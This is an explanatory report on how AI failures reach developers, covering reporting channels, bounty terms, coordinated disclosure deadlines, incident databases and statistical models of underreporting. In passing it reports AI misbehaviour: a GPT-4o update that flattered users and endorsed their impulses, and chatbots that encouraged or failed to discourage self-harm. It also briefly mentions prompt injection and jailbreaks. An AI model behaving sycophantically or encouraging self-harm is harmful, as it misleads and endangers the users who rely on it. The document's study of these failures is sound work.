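# How reporting channels affect which AI failures get fixed

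## How an AI failure reaches the people who can fix it

Reporting channels are the ways the makers of AI systems learn about failures. The five main channels are public posts and press coverage, private reports, bounty programs, automated monitoring, and disclosure to regulators. A failure is behaviour of an AI system that causes or could cause harm, even if nobody notices it.

Developers can fix only the failures they know about, and each reporting channel picks up some kinds of failure more easily than others. If a chatbot insults a celebrity, newspapers will probably report it within a day, but if it gives slightly wrong dosing advice to a few thousand people in separate conversations, it may never draw a complaint.

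### From event to repair

The clearest description of this process comes from software security. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, sets out six phases in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the fix. In the third phase, called triage, staff decide whether a report is true, how serious it is and who should handle it. AI failures follow much the same route. A person or program detects the failure and reports it, staff triage the report and assign it to a team, and the team changes something. The process can stop at any of these steps.

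OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how a harmless failure reached people who could fix it. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming at the time. Months later, with GPT-5.4, the words became more common still, and a second analysis found that 66.7% of the uses of "goblin" came from the 2.5% of responses written in an optional "Nerdy" personality. The company traced the problem to a reward signal in training, which scored answers with the creature words above answers without them in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

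The users in this case had complained about tone and hadn't mentioned goblins. An employee added "goblin" to the list on a hunch, but the people who first triaged the issue didn't pursue it because the numbers seemed small. A failure can reach the people able to fix it and still go unrepaired for months.

### The five channels

Anyone with an account, or any journalist, can make a public report, and the developer reads it along with everyone else. It requires no form or minimum evidence, but engineers may learn little about the cause of a failure from a screenshot that embarrasses their company. In January 2026 the Guardian reported misleading health information in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Google had its clinicians review the examples and removed some of the summaries, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026).

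A user or outside researcher can send a private report to the developer by form or email, but the right address can be hard to find. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases, and found that many AI researchers did not know of the routes OpenAI and Anthropic offer. They think this is one reason people post so many jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse) on social media instead. Only three of the 12 systems let reporters stay anonymous. The number of required fields ranged from four on one of OpenAI's forms to as many as 20 at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

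Developers told the survey team that to act on a report, they need to know the model, its version, the location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. A careful reporter can therefore fill in every field, even on a long form, and still not give engineers enough information to find the fault.

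Bug bounties pay outsiders to find flaws of the kinds a developer lists, and the company's triage staff judge the reports. These reports must meet a higher standard than ordinary private ones. The safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March covers prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's wishes. The injection must work at least 50% of the time. Reports of other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents must show "plausible and material harm". For flaws outside the listed categories, OpenAI considers a reward case by case if the flaw leads directly to user harm and discrete steps would remedy it. SecurityWeek puts the top payment at $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible problems reported with clear recommendations. These terms encourage bounty hunters to look for well-defined, repeatable faults with an obvious fix rather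 than document vague ones.

Automated monitoring does not depend on anyone reporting a failure. Developers run filters and classifiers (models that label conversations or actions, for example as harmful or harmless) on a system's inputs and outputs, and their own staff receive the results. Staff see a signal, such as an anomaly or a count that crosses a threshold, instead of a written report, and someone must decide beforehand what to measure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) credits these tools with finding signals that people could not find by hand at such scale, but warns that the volume of signals is itself becoming a problem.

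Reports to regulators usually come from a company that makes or runs the AI system, because the law requires it to report. The law also sets what the report must contain and when it is due. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) reports that the EU AI Act's deadlines for serious incidents range from 2 to 15 days. A regulator cannot retrain a model, and a developer that files a report already knows about the failure, so this channel works mainly by putting pressure on the developer. The developer learns of a failure this way only when someone else files the report, such as a hospital that uses the system.

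### Coordinated disclosure and its deadline

Security researchers have an established practice for private reports, called coordinated disclosure, and much of the thinking about reporting AI failures starts from it.

1. The finder writes privately to the vendor, the company or project that maintains the software, with a technical description of the flaw and often a date on which the details will become public.
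2. The vendor checks that the flaw is real and ranks it against its other work.
3. The vendor writes and tests a patch, and the reporter confirms that it works.
4. If the vendor does not answer, or several vendors share the flaw, an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in.
5. Finder and vendor publish the flaw together with its remedy. If the deadline passes first, the finder publishes anyway.
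6. Whoever runs the software installs the patch.

The usual deadline has been 90 days. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, explains that it sets a deadline because its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors decide when to publish, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. By July 2025, the team had reported 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline, and only 95 had become public without a patch, so vendors fixed 95.5% in time. It seems fairly clear that vendors improved, but Project Zero gives no overall figures for the earlier period, so it is hard to judge by how much.

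Deadlines may also change which bugs vendors fix first. Project Zero understands that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others that carry no deadline. Silvanovich (2026) recounts in *Policy and Disclosure* that, when the team revised its policy in 2026, vendors raised a similar concern that too aggressive a deadline would push them to fix the bugs under it before more severe ones. Both claims rest on the word of the people involved rather than on a count. If they are right, the order in which bugs get fixed depends partly on who reported them and on what terms.

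Project Zero will shorten its 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts its deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Both organisations give much the same reason, which is that 90 days made sense when a flaw could be expected to stay secret for months, but AI models now find the same bugs independently and help attackers exploit them. These rules cover flaws in ordinary software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* generally excludes reports that outsiders make to Anthropic, which fall under a separate policy.

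### Why models fit the practice less well

A typical software bug suits this procedure because everyone can agree on whether it is there. The finder lists the steps that trigger it, the vendor follows them and sees the same bug, and after the patch the steps no longer trigger it.

There is no settled agreement on what counts as a flaw in a model that errs some of the time. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, use the example of a spam filter. Its users expect it to miss some messages, so a report of one missed email is of almost no use, and even thousands of them may lead only to a small update of the training data. A report that explains how to get past the filter is more useful. For most model failures, the reporter has to establish an error rate, which takes many trials and a fair sample, whereas a security researcher needs only one working demonstration.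 The exceptions are outputs so bad that even one is unacceptable. A vendor can also reject a valid report by claiming that the error rate is normal, and outsiders usually lack the data to check. Cattell and colleagues want an independent panel to settle such disputes.

Fixing an AI model is also less straightforward than installing a software patch, because it may mean retraining the model or changing its stated purpose. Most consumer models run on the developer's servers, where users cannot see which version they are using. Once the developer makes a change, outsiders cannot reproduce the original fault, and it may return in a later version.

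The older practice can still work for models. Google researchers who found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT told OpenAI privately and published after the standard 90 days, as Cattell and colleagues note. But few model failures resemble a software bug as closely as this one, an attack that could be written down as a set of steps.

A trick that works on one company's model often works on another's, so publishing it on a date agreed with only one developer can expose the others. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, according to the FLARE-AI survey, so the finder has to write to every affected company separately and use each one's own form.

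*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard flaw report, broad disclosure programs with legal protection for good-faith researchers, and shared infrastructure to distribute the reports. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel) gives the details. A report would name the system, give timestamps, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, list the policies it violates, and include tags that help staff prioritize. For bad outputs, it should also state how often they appear for relevant prompts, which addresses the spam-filter problem. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to every developer, host or agency concerned and set the delay before publication.

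FLARE-AI, the 2026 follow-up, implements part of this with an open-source form that has six required fields and can send one report to several recipients. Its designers consulted 49 experts and faced a trade-off, because reporters wanted short forms and recipients wanted detail. The form should help people who know they have found a flaw, but it does much less for someone who never learned that a chatbot gave them bad advice.

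### Narrow and general fixes

If a report gets through, the developer can choose from several repairs that differ in how much of the problem they remove. A narrow fix blocks the reported output or query but leaves the cause in place. A general fix changes the model, its training or the product to remove the cause of a whole class of failures.

| Repair | What the developer does | What can remain | Kind |
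|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a query | Switches off the AI answer for particular wordings | The same answer to other wordings | Narrow |
| Adding a filter | Runs a second model that stops a type of output | The tendency itself, and whatever the filter misses | Narrow in cause, sometimes wide in coverage |
| Changing the system prompt | Edits the standing instructions the model receives | The trained habit | Narrow |
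| Rolling back | Restores the previous version | Faults older than the update | General, for faults the update introduced |
| Retraining | Changes the data or rewards that taught the behaviour | Little, if the diagnosis is right | General |
| Withdrawing a feature | Removes the part of the product that fails | Habits the model has carried elsewhere | General only if the feature is the whole cause |

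Google responded to the Guardian's story with a narrow fix, removing the summaries for two questions about the normal range of liver tests. Android Authority reported that slightly different wording, such as "lft reference range", still brought up a summary. According to Storyboard18, those variants no longer showed summaries some hours after the Guardian's story, but Google still offered to answer the same questions in its AI Mode. Google said that it also works on "broad improvements", and that its clinicians had found much of the disputed information accurate. A press report gives a company the exact wording that failed, so blocking that wording is probably the easiest response.

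Developers often apply a narrow fix while they work on a general one. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the company could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

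OpenAI needed more than one fix for its models' mentions of goblins. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. GPT-5.5 never had that personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data for future models, and in the meantime added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. Anyone observing Codex from outside would have had trouble telling which of these changes had reduced the mentions.

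### Public incident databases

Some failures also enter a public record. An incident is a failure, or a set of related failures, that someone has recorded as causing or nearly causing harm, and an incident database is a searchable collection of incidents. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which is meant to make similar incidents less likely. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that its editors had catalogued more than 750 incidents from over 3,000 published reports by 2024. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on news media, and a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, also takes submissions from the public.

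These collections serve researchers and policymakers more than engineers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), for instance, compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose in filings to the US securities regulator. But new entries can take days, weeks or months to appear, and many rest on press stories that lack the technical detail an engineer needs to repair a fault. In the FLARE-AI survey, neither the AI Incident Database nor AIAAIC coordinated with other organisations over the reports it received. The collections influence repairs mostly indirectly, through outside pressure on developers.

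The number of entries also doesn't measure the number of harms. Paeth and colleagues point out that a popular chatbot that invents even a small share of its answers can affect thousands of people in nearly the same way, and editors have to decide whether to count that as one incident or thousands. Harm spread thinly across a society is even harder to record, because it may not be visible in any single person.

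*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into an incident database as a funnel. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as its source, record it and pass the record on. The record must then be picked up and fall within the database's scope. Repair is a second funnel, which ends with triage and the choice of a fix. The failures that get fixed may not be representative of those that occur.

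## A model of which failures get reported

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Mengesha and colleagues, describes a funnel of six filters between the failures that occur and those recorded in an incident database. How much the two groups differ depends on what each filter removes. The paper gives the example of a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country, a harm that could be filtered out at any of the six steps.

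1. Detection: an applicant sees one refusal and cannot compare it with the neighbours' results.
2. Attribution: the applicant may blame the bank's rules or an old missed payment rather than the model.
3. Recording: the bank keeps its scores but may never sort them by postcode.
4. Disclosure: no single applicant can afford to pursue the matter, and no journalist takes it up.
5. Capture: even if a local newspaper ran the story, the database's contributors might not read it.
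6. Scope: slightly lower scores across a district may not fit the database's definition of an incident.

In the example, people eventually stop using the system, and nobody ever names the pattern. Slow, diffuse harms like this have a low inclusion probability, the chance that a given kind of failure ends up in a given record. The probability is high for a shocking chatbot output that goes viral and draws a public statement from the company, and for a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. Biased algorithms that end up in court fall in between.

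### Why the biases multiply

A failure must pass all six filters to reach the database, so its probability of inclusion is the product of six pass rates, each measured among the failures that passed the earlier filters. If dramatic failures are twice as likely as quiet ones to pass each filter, they are 2⁶, or 64, times as likely to reach the database, even though no single filter looks badly skewed.

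The biases build up like this only if the filters favour the same failures, which they probably do for the most part. If a popular chatbot suddenly and obviously harms a well-off English speaker, that person is more likely to notice, keep a screenshot and find a reporter who cares. There are exceptions. For example, Mengesha and colleagues mention that governments may suppress terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons, which would remove some of the most dramatic cases at the disclosure stage.

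A raw count of reports therefore mixes three quantities:

reports = exposure × failures per use × inclusion probability

Exposure is how often people use a system in a way that could lead to the harm. The number of reports can rise because more people use the system, the system has become worse, or people have become more willing to report the harm.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot sometimes produces a shocking output and sometimes flatters users into following bad advice. The numbers below are invented. To save space, the table combines recording with disclosure and capture with scope.

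| | Shocking output | Flattering bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences per month | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Somebody notices the harm | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| They recognise the chatbot as the cause | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| They record it and pass it on | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| The report enters the database | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inclusion probability | 4.05% | 0.005% |
| Reports per month | about 40 | 5 |

The flattering advice is 100 times as common as the shocking output, but anyone reading the database would think the shocking output was eight times as common, because each instance of it is 810 times as likely to be included. Someone who knew both inclusion probabilities could divide each count by its probability to recover the true totals, but those probabilities can't be worked out from the database.

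The ranking can also change without any change in the chatbot. If a better reporting button raised the third rate for flattering advice from 0.01 to 0.1, the database would receive 50 reports of it a month, more than of the shocking output. The example also considers only frequency, so a developer might still be right to fix the shocking output first if each occurrence did enough damage.

### From report to repair

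The six filters cover only the steps up to a failure's entry in the database. To model which failures get fixed, we need a seventh filter, the chance that a report leads to a fix once it reaches someone who can make one.

This filter works a little differently because one report can be enough to prompt a fix. Suppose the developer receives all the reports in the example, and each has an independent 5% chance of prompting a fix. The chance that at least one of n reports succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which in a month is about 87% for the 40 reports of shocking output and about 23% for the five reports of flattering advice. The flattery, though more common, therefore takes longer to get fixed, but it is fixed eventually. If staff instead act only on faults with at least ten reports a month, they fix the shocking output and never fix the flattery. Actual triage probably lies between the two. OpenAI's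 first look at its models' goblins was closer to the threshold rule, because it went no further when the numbers seemed small.

The form of complaints may matter as well as their number. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares two problems with ChatGPT from the spring of 2025. The sycophantic GPT-4o update affected nearly everyone, and people posted funny or alarming examples on Twitter, where likes and reposts roughly showed how many others agreed. OpenAI soon rolled the update back. Around the same time, Reddit threads described people who had developed "spiritual delusions" in conversation with ChatGPT, some of them in severe mental health crises. National magazines covered the story, but by June the researchers had seen no OpenAI post that addressed the problem directly. They suspect that individual stories are less persuasive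 than a visible mass of similar complaints.

The comparison is suggestive at best. As they acknowledge, a rollback easily fixed the sycophancy, while the delusions were probably harder to fix and in many cases had begun before the update. A developer that cared equally about both problems might have addressed them in the same order.

### Reporting rates in other fields

Researchers in other fields have measured parts of this funnel by comparing reports with some independent count of the harms.

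The largest body of evidence concerns the side effects of drugs. Health authorities run spontaneous reporting systems, to which health workers report suspected side effects. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. These studies searched intensively for side effects among patients, then checked how many had been reported to the system. In the median study, 94% had not been reported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

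Serious reactions are only somewhat more likely to be reported than others. In five studies of general practice, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was 95% even for serious reactions. Reporting rates also vary widely between particular reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which the national program had received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. At a single Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. These two figures come from different countries and settings, so the type of reaction alone can't explain the gap.

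These figures cover the first four filters together, since a doctor may fail to notice a reaction, fail to connect it with the drug, or not send the form. For AI, they are mainly a warning that voluntary reports may miss most failures. Health workers have medical training and an official place to send reports, yet most reactions still go unreported. Chatbot users have less relevant training and less access to an official reporting channel. But pressing a button under a bad answer takes less effort than filling in a medical form, so the reporting rate for AI could be higher or lower.

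Fraud surveys isolate disclosure better, because they ask people who already know they were cheated. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, used surveys that the US Federal Trade Commission sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. Victims complained to someone beyond their family and friends in about 45% of cases, but they complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private organisation that handles complaints about companies) in only about 4.8%.

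The closest AI equivalent is a user who realises that a chatbot misled them. The fraud figure falls between the invented rates of 0.1 for recording and 0.01 for disclosure, so those rates are at least plausible.

Mengesha and colleagues use the 4.8% reporting rate to estimate around 850,000 victims from about 42,000 complaints to the FBI in 2024 about a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the bureau associates with AI-generated media. The estimate depends mostly on the multiplier of 20, which comes from surveys of a much wider range of frauds, the last of them in 2017. The estimate would be 420,000 victims if 10% of them complained, and 2.1 million if 2% did.

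Fraud complaints also show why a group's share of reports can mislead. Raval (2019), in *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?*, examined millions of complaints and found more per person in heavily Black, richer, better educated, older and more urban communities, and fewer in heavily Hispanic ones. The pattern also varied with the agency that received the complaints. But *New report* (2018), by the US consumer group Consumer Action, quotes an FTC study which found that, after accounting for how often people in each area were defrauded, people in heavily Black areas were 44% less likely to complain and those in heavily Hispanic areas 36% less likely.

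The two findings for heavily Black areas can both be true. If fraud is twice as common in one area as in another, and its victims are 44% less likely to complain, residents still file 2 × 0.56 = 1.12 times as many complaints per person, though this is fewer than their share of the fraud would predict. The same could happen with AI if a group of users encountered a fault more often but was less likely to report it.

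If a neighbourhood reports few fallen trees to the city, either few trees have fallen or few people bother to report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) separates the two using duplicate reports. Once one resident has reported a tree, the city knows it is there, and how quickly further reports of the same tree arrive indicates how readily the neighbours report.

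They applied this to more than 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and more than 900,000 to two Chicago departments. Residents of some neighbourhoods reported incidents three times as quickly as residents of others, after allowing for the characteristics of the incident. In New York, reporting was faster in neighbourhoods that were denser, richer and whiter and had more college graduates.

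A developer could try the same method on a fault that everyone using one version of a model sees, by timing the repeat reports after the first. It would work less well for most chatbot failures, because usually only one person sees a given answer, whereas anyone who walks past a fallen tree can see it. Staff would also have to decide which answers count as the same fault.

There is evidence about why people don't report online abuse, but neither of the two studies here gives a reporting rate. *Digital harms victims rarely report abuse and harassment*, from RMIT University in Australia, reviewed the reporting pages of 28 platforms. The pages lacked links to the relevant policy, hid how the platform reaches its decisions, and left no room for people to describe what happened in their own words. The researchers think this partly explains why people rarely report, but a review of web pages cannot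 show how many users gave up because of them.

For *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 people who had recently flagged a post, most of them from marginalised groups. They flagged posts to keep the platform pleasant for others and expected others to do the same, but they found it a burden to fit a complaint into the platform's categories and worried about privacy. Since all 25 had flagged something, the interviews are weak evidence about people who never do. Privacy worries may well be stronger with chatbots, where reporting an answer can mean handing over a private conversation.

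Some flags also come from people who have suffered no harm. Zhang and colleagues cite research on gamers who flagged teammates they blamed for losing, and on fans of Chinese celebrities who organised mass reports to get critical posts taken down. A model of reporting has to account for these false reports as well as harms that go unreported.

### Trends over time

Skewed reports can still support some comparisons, most simply between two periods. If the inclusion probability stays the same, it cancels out, so the ratio of this year's reports to last year's equals the ratio of the harms.

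Mengesha and colleagues rely on a model of which failures get reported when they estimate trends, and one of their cases shows how misleading raw counts can be without one. They looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm in a US user, or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use, they estimated that there were 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, a rise of about two-thirds. Conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million.

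So the number of database entries rose sixfold and the estimated harm rose 1.7-fold, while the share of these conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to about 33%. Someone who had only the database would conclude that chatbots had become far more dangerous, even though each conversation had probably become safer.

The estimates of harm are rough. They apply error rates that OpenAI measured on "challenging" conversations to all such conversations, which probably overstates the total. They also assume every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT. An equally large error in both years would not change the trend, but the researchers' model gives only a 58.6% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell.

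### What over-representation can prove

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) compare groups of people who use the same system and work out when a group's excess of reports proves an excess of harm. Their key quantity is the report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of actual harms. The reports include false ones, so a group that often complains without cause has a high ratio.

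Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users write in Spanish, and they send 35% of the reports.

1. The group is over-represented by a factor of 0.35/0.20 = 1.75. By Bayes' rule, this is also the number of reports per person in the group divided by the number per person among all users.
2. Reports per person equal harms per person multiplied by the report-to-incidence ratio.
3. Dividing the group's figures by the average for all users gives 1.75 = relative risk × (the group's report-to-incidence ratio ÷ the average ratio). Relative risk here means the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate.
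4. If the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, its relative risk must be at least 1.75/b.

If a group is over-represented in reports by a factor of at least β, and reports at most b times as much per harm as the average user, its relative risk is at least β/b. For Spanish writers, β = 1.75. If they report at most 25% more per harm than the average user, then b = 1.25 and their relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, so they suffer at least 40% more harm than average. If they might report twice as much per harm, then b = 2 and the bound is 0.875. This is below 1, so the reports don't show whether Spanish writers suffer more or less harm than average.

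The relative risk that can be inferred from reports therefore depends on b, which cannot be estimated from reports alone. The city data give a rough idea of its size. Suppose reports per harm varied among groups as much as reporting speed varied among neighbourhoods, with rates spread evenly between the slowest and one three times as fast. The group most ready to report would then do so at 1.5 times the average rate. An over-representation of 1.75 in that group would still show a relative risk of about 1.17, which is a real difference but much smaller than the raw share of reports suggests.

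The bound can show that an over-represented group suffers more harm, but it cannot rule out greater harm in a group that sends few reports, such as the heavily Hispanic areas in the fraud data. It also works much better for comparing groups that suffer the same harm than for comparing different kinds of failure. In the worked example, one fault's inclusion probability was 810 times the other's, and with b anywhere near that size, no realistic excess of reports would prove that one fault does more harm.

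Dai, Gradu and colleagues also give a formula for a group's absolute rate of harm. It requires assumptions about how often harmed members of the group report (the "true" rate) and how often unharmed members do (the "false" rate), both as multiples of the average reporting rate over the whole population. The rate of harm is then at least (β − false) / (true − false). With β = 1.5, a false rate of 1 and a true rate of 2, at least half the group has suffered the harm. This result depends heavily on the two assumed rates. If harmed members reported at six times the average, the same β would imply a harm rate of at least 10%.

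### The vaccine and mortgage tests

In practice, reports arrive one at a time, and an administrator who checks the totals after each one will eventually see an excess that is due only to chance. Dai, Gradu and colleagues use sequential tests, which require enough evidence to account for repeated checking and for the number of groups. They tried three versions on two datasets.

The first set came from VAERS, the US system for reports of harm after vaccination. COVID-19 vaccines were already known to raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, in young men. The researchers went through the myocarditis reports in the order they had arrived and compared each group's share of reports with its share of vaccinations, for 29 groups defined by age and sex. They looked for groups whose share of reports was at least twice their share of vaccinations, assuming that no group made false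 reports at more than twice the average reporting rate.

All three tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 69 reports, which corresponds to dates from 22 February to 28 March 2021. Boys aged 12 to 17 followed in May, the month the vaccine was authorised for ages 12 to 15. The researchers think such a test might have identified the problem from less data than the original studies used.

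This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which side effect to look for and which groups should be over-represented. They also had vaccination figures by age and by sex, which they used to estimate how many people in each group had received the vaccine. A chatbot's developer may not know its users' age or sex, and an outside organisation would know even less. Neither can calculate over-representation without knowing the make-up of the user population.

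The mortgage test was harder. It used 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants at three of the largest US lenders, in which journalists had earlier found racial disparities. The harm was a refused loan despite a healthy ratio of debt to income, and there were 115 groups by race, sex and age. No reports existed, so the researchers simulated them in three ways:

- Refused applicants in better financial health were more likely to report, with probabilities from 0.1 up to 0.9. The highest report-to-incidence ratio of any group was then 1.4 times the average.
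- Every refused applicant reported, whatever their finances. The highest ratio was 2.3 times the average.
- Applicants in worse financial health were more likely to report, with the probabilities reversed. The highest ratio was 2.7 times the average.

With the threshold at 1.2, the version the researchers recommend flagged its first group sooner as reporting got worse, after an average of 638, 519 and 403 reports. The groups it flagged also tended to be less severely harmed, with true relative risks averaging 1.70, 1.65 and 1.65.

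The tests did better here than the theorem guarantees. Even at the highest threshold tried, 1.8, a b of 2.3 gives a bound of 0.78, which is too low to show above-average harm, yet the groups flagged first had suffered well above average harm. The theorem assumes that a flagged group has the most extreme reporting, but the groups the tests flagged first usually did not. However, at a threshold of 1.6, with the worst-off applicants reporting most, the quickest version flagged groups whose true relative risk averaged only 1.05, barely above average. The researchers chose all three reporting patterns themselves, so the results show how the method handles those patterns, and real applicants might behave differently.

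### Collecting reports in order to count them

These methods need many reports about one system, gathered continuously, which most existing channels don't provide. Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a channel for this called aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular system would report their experiences, an administrator would combine the reports over time, and certain results would trigger action. In June 2025 they knew of no such scheme in mainstream public use for AI.

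In one of their imagined cases, a hospital uses an AI tool to write up appointments. Staff and patients report errors, and the combined reports show that the tool keeps making mistakes when it writes up visits about pregnancy complications. The hospital tells the developer and meanwhile gives its maternity staff guidance on using the tool. Each report may have looked unimportant on its own, and a patient who found one mistake could not have known about the pattern.

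The researchers contrast two existing US systems to show what combining reports adds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to the bank, which has to respond. The customer may get an answer, but the researchers know of no enforcement or new law that came from the complaints taken together, even though academics have found troubling patterns in them. VAERS staff look for side effects that turn up unusually often, and have found several that way. For AI developers, receiving individual complaints would tend to produce narrow fixes, while looking for patterns across reports would at least give them a chance to notice that a general fix is needed.

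The seventh filter depends partly on who runs the scheme. A developer has the logs and can change the model, but it can also ignore the results or withhold them. An outside group can go to the press or the courts, but it sees little beyond the reports and often runs out of money. In a Mozilla project, volunteers used a browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. The project found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos and that people who did not speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. A similar project on ride-hailing drivers' pay, however, influenced legislation.

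The scheme would mostly improve disclosure. It would also improve attribution to some extent, since a person unsure whether the AI was at fault could still send a report. The proposal acknowledges that people might not take part, or might try to game the scheme. It would do little to improve detection. In the worked example, users notice 5% of the flattering advice, which would be plenty if those users reported it, but a harm that no user notices will produce no reports however good the form is.

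### Estimating the failures nobody recorded

One cautious way to handle missing reports is to calculate the lowest and highest values the true figure could take. Suppose 30% of recorded incidents involve children, and the record misses 94% of all incidents, as the median drug study found. If none of the missing incidents involve children, the true share is 1.8%. If all of them do, it is 95.8%. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends bounds of this general type for AI incident databases and notes that they widen as the unreported share grows. At the underreporting rates seen in other fields, they are too wide to be much use.

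Capture-recapture gives a single estimate instead, at the price of a strong assumption. Ecologists developed it to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to correct for missed cases. It needs two lists of the same kind of event. If the first has n1 events, the second has n2, and m appear on both, the estimated total is

N ≈ n1 · n2 / m

Suppose one database lists 200 incidents, another lists 150, and 30 appear in both. The first database lists 30 of the second's 150, or 20%. If it also lists 20% of all incidents, its 200 entries imply a total of 1,000. The two databases together list 320 different incidents, so 680 would be missing from both.

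The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. This assumption fails when databases draw on the same news, because a widely covered incident tends to enter both and an uncovered one enters neither. The overlap m is then too large and the estimate too small. If the same two databases shared 100 incidents instead of 30, the formula would give 300, even if the true total were 1,000. This is a practical problem for AI, since Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably rely on substantially overlapping sources. They treat the databases' counts only as a lower limit on the harm.

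The problem would remain even if the editors worked independently. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, of which 200 are dramatic and 800 quiet, and each database independently records half of the dramatic ones and 1% of the quiet ones. Each would list about 108 incidents, about 50 of which would appear in both, and the formula would estimate a total of roughly 233. That is close to the number of dramatic incidents and leaves out almost all of the quiet ones.

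The estimated total can also be too high. If a bounty program required participants to keep their findings secret, few of those findings would appear in the press, and the small overlap between the lists would inflate the estimate. Separate estimates for dramatic and quiet incidents would help in principle, but with only about 0.08 quiet incidents expected on both lists, there would usually be no overlap to divide by. A list of quiet failures has to come from a source that doesn't depend on complaints, such as a random sample of conversations.

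## What news-based incident databases contain and miss

The largest public lists of AI incidents come from news coverage rather than random samples, so they draw on failures that journalists thought worth reporting. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both group articles about the same event under one title. Volunteers and editors choose what enters the AI Incident Database, while language models sort the news for the OECD monitor.

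| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Volunteers submit articles and editors check them | Models classify clusters of news articles |
| Size in mid-2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm | Harm (an incident) or plausible future harm (a hazard) |
| Typical counting error | Several events under one title | One event under several titles |

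### Human editors

By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Of these, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 (84%), and an unknown number of anonymous people had sent the rest. Most submissions are news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Contributors mostly send in stories they happen to read, although some set up keyword alerts or use translation tools to search foreign news. Editors then try to isolate a distinct event in each submission.

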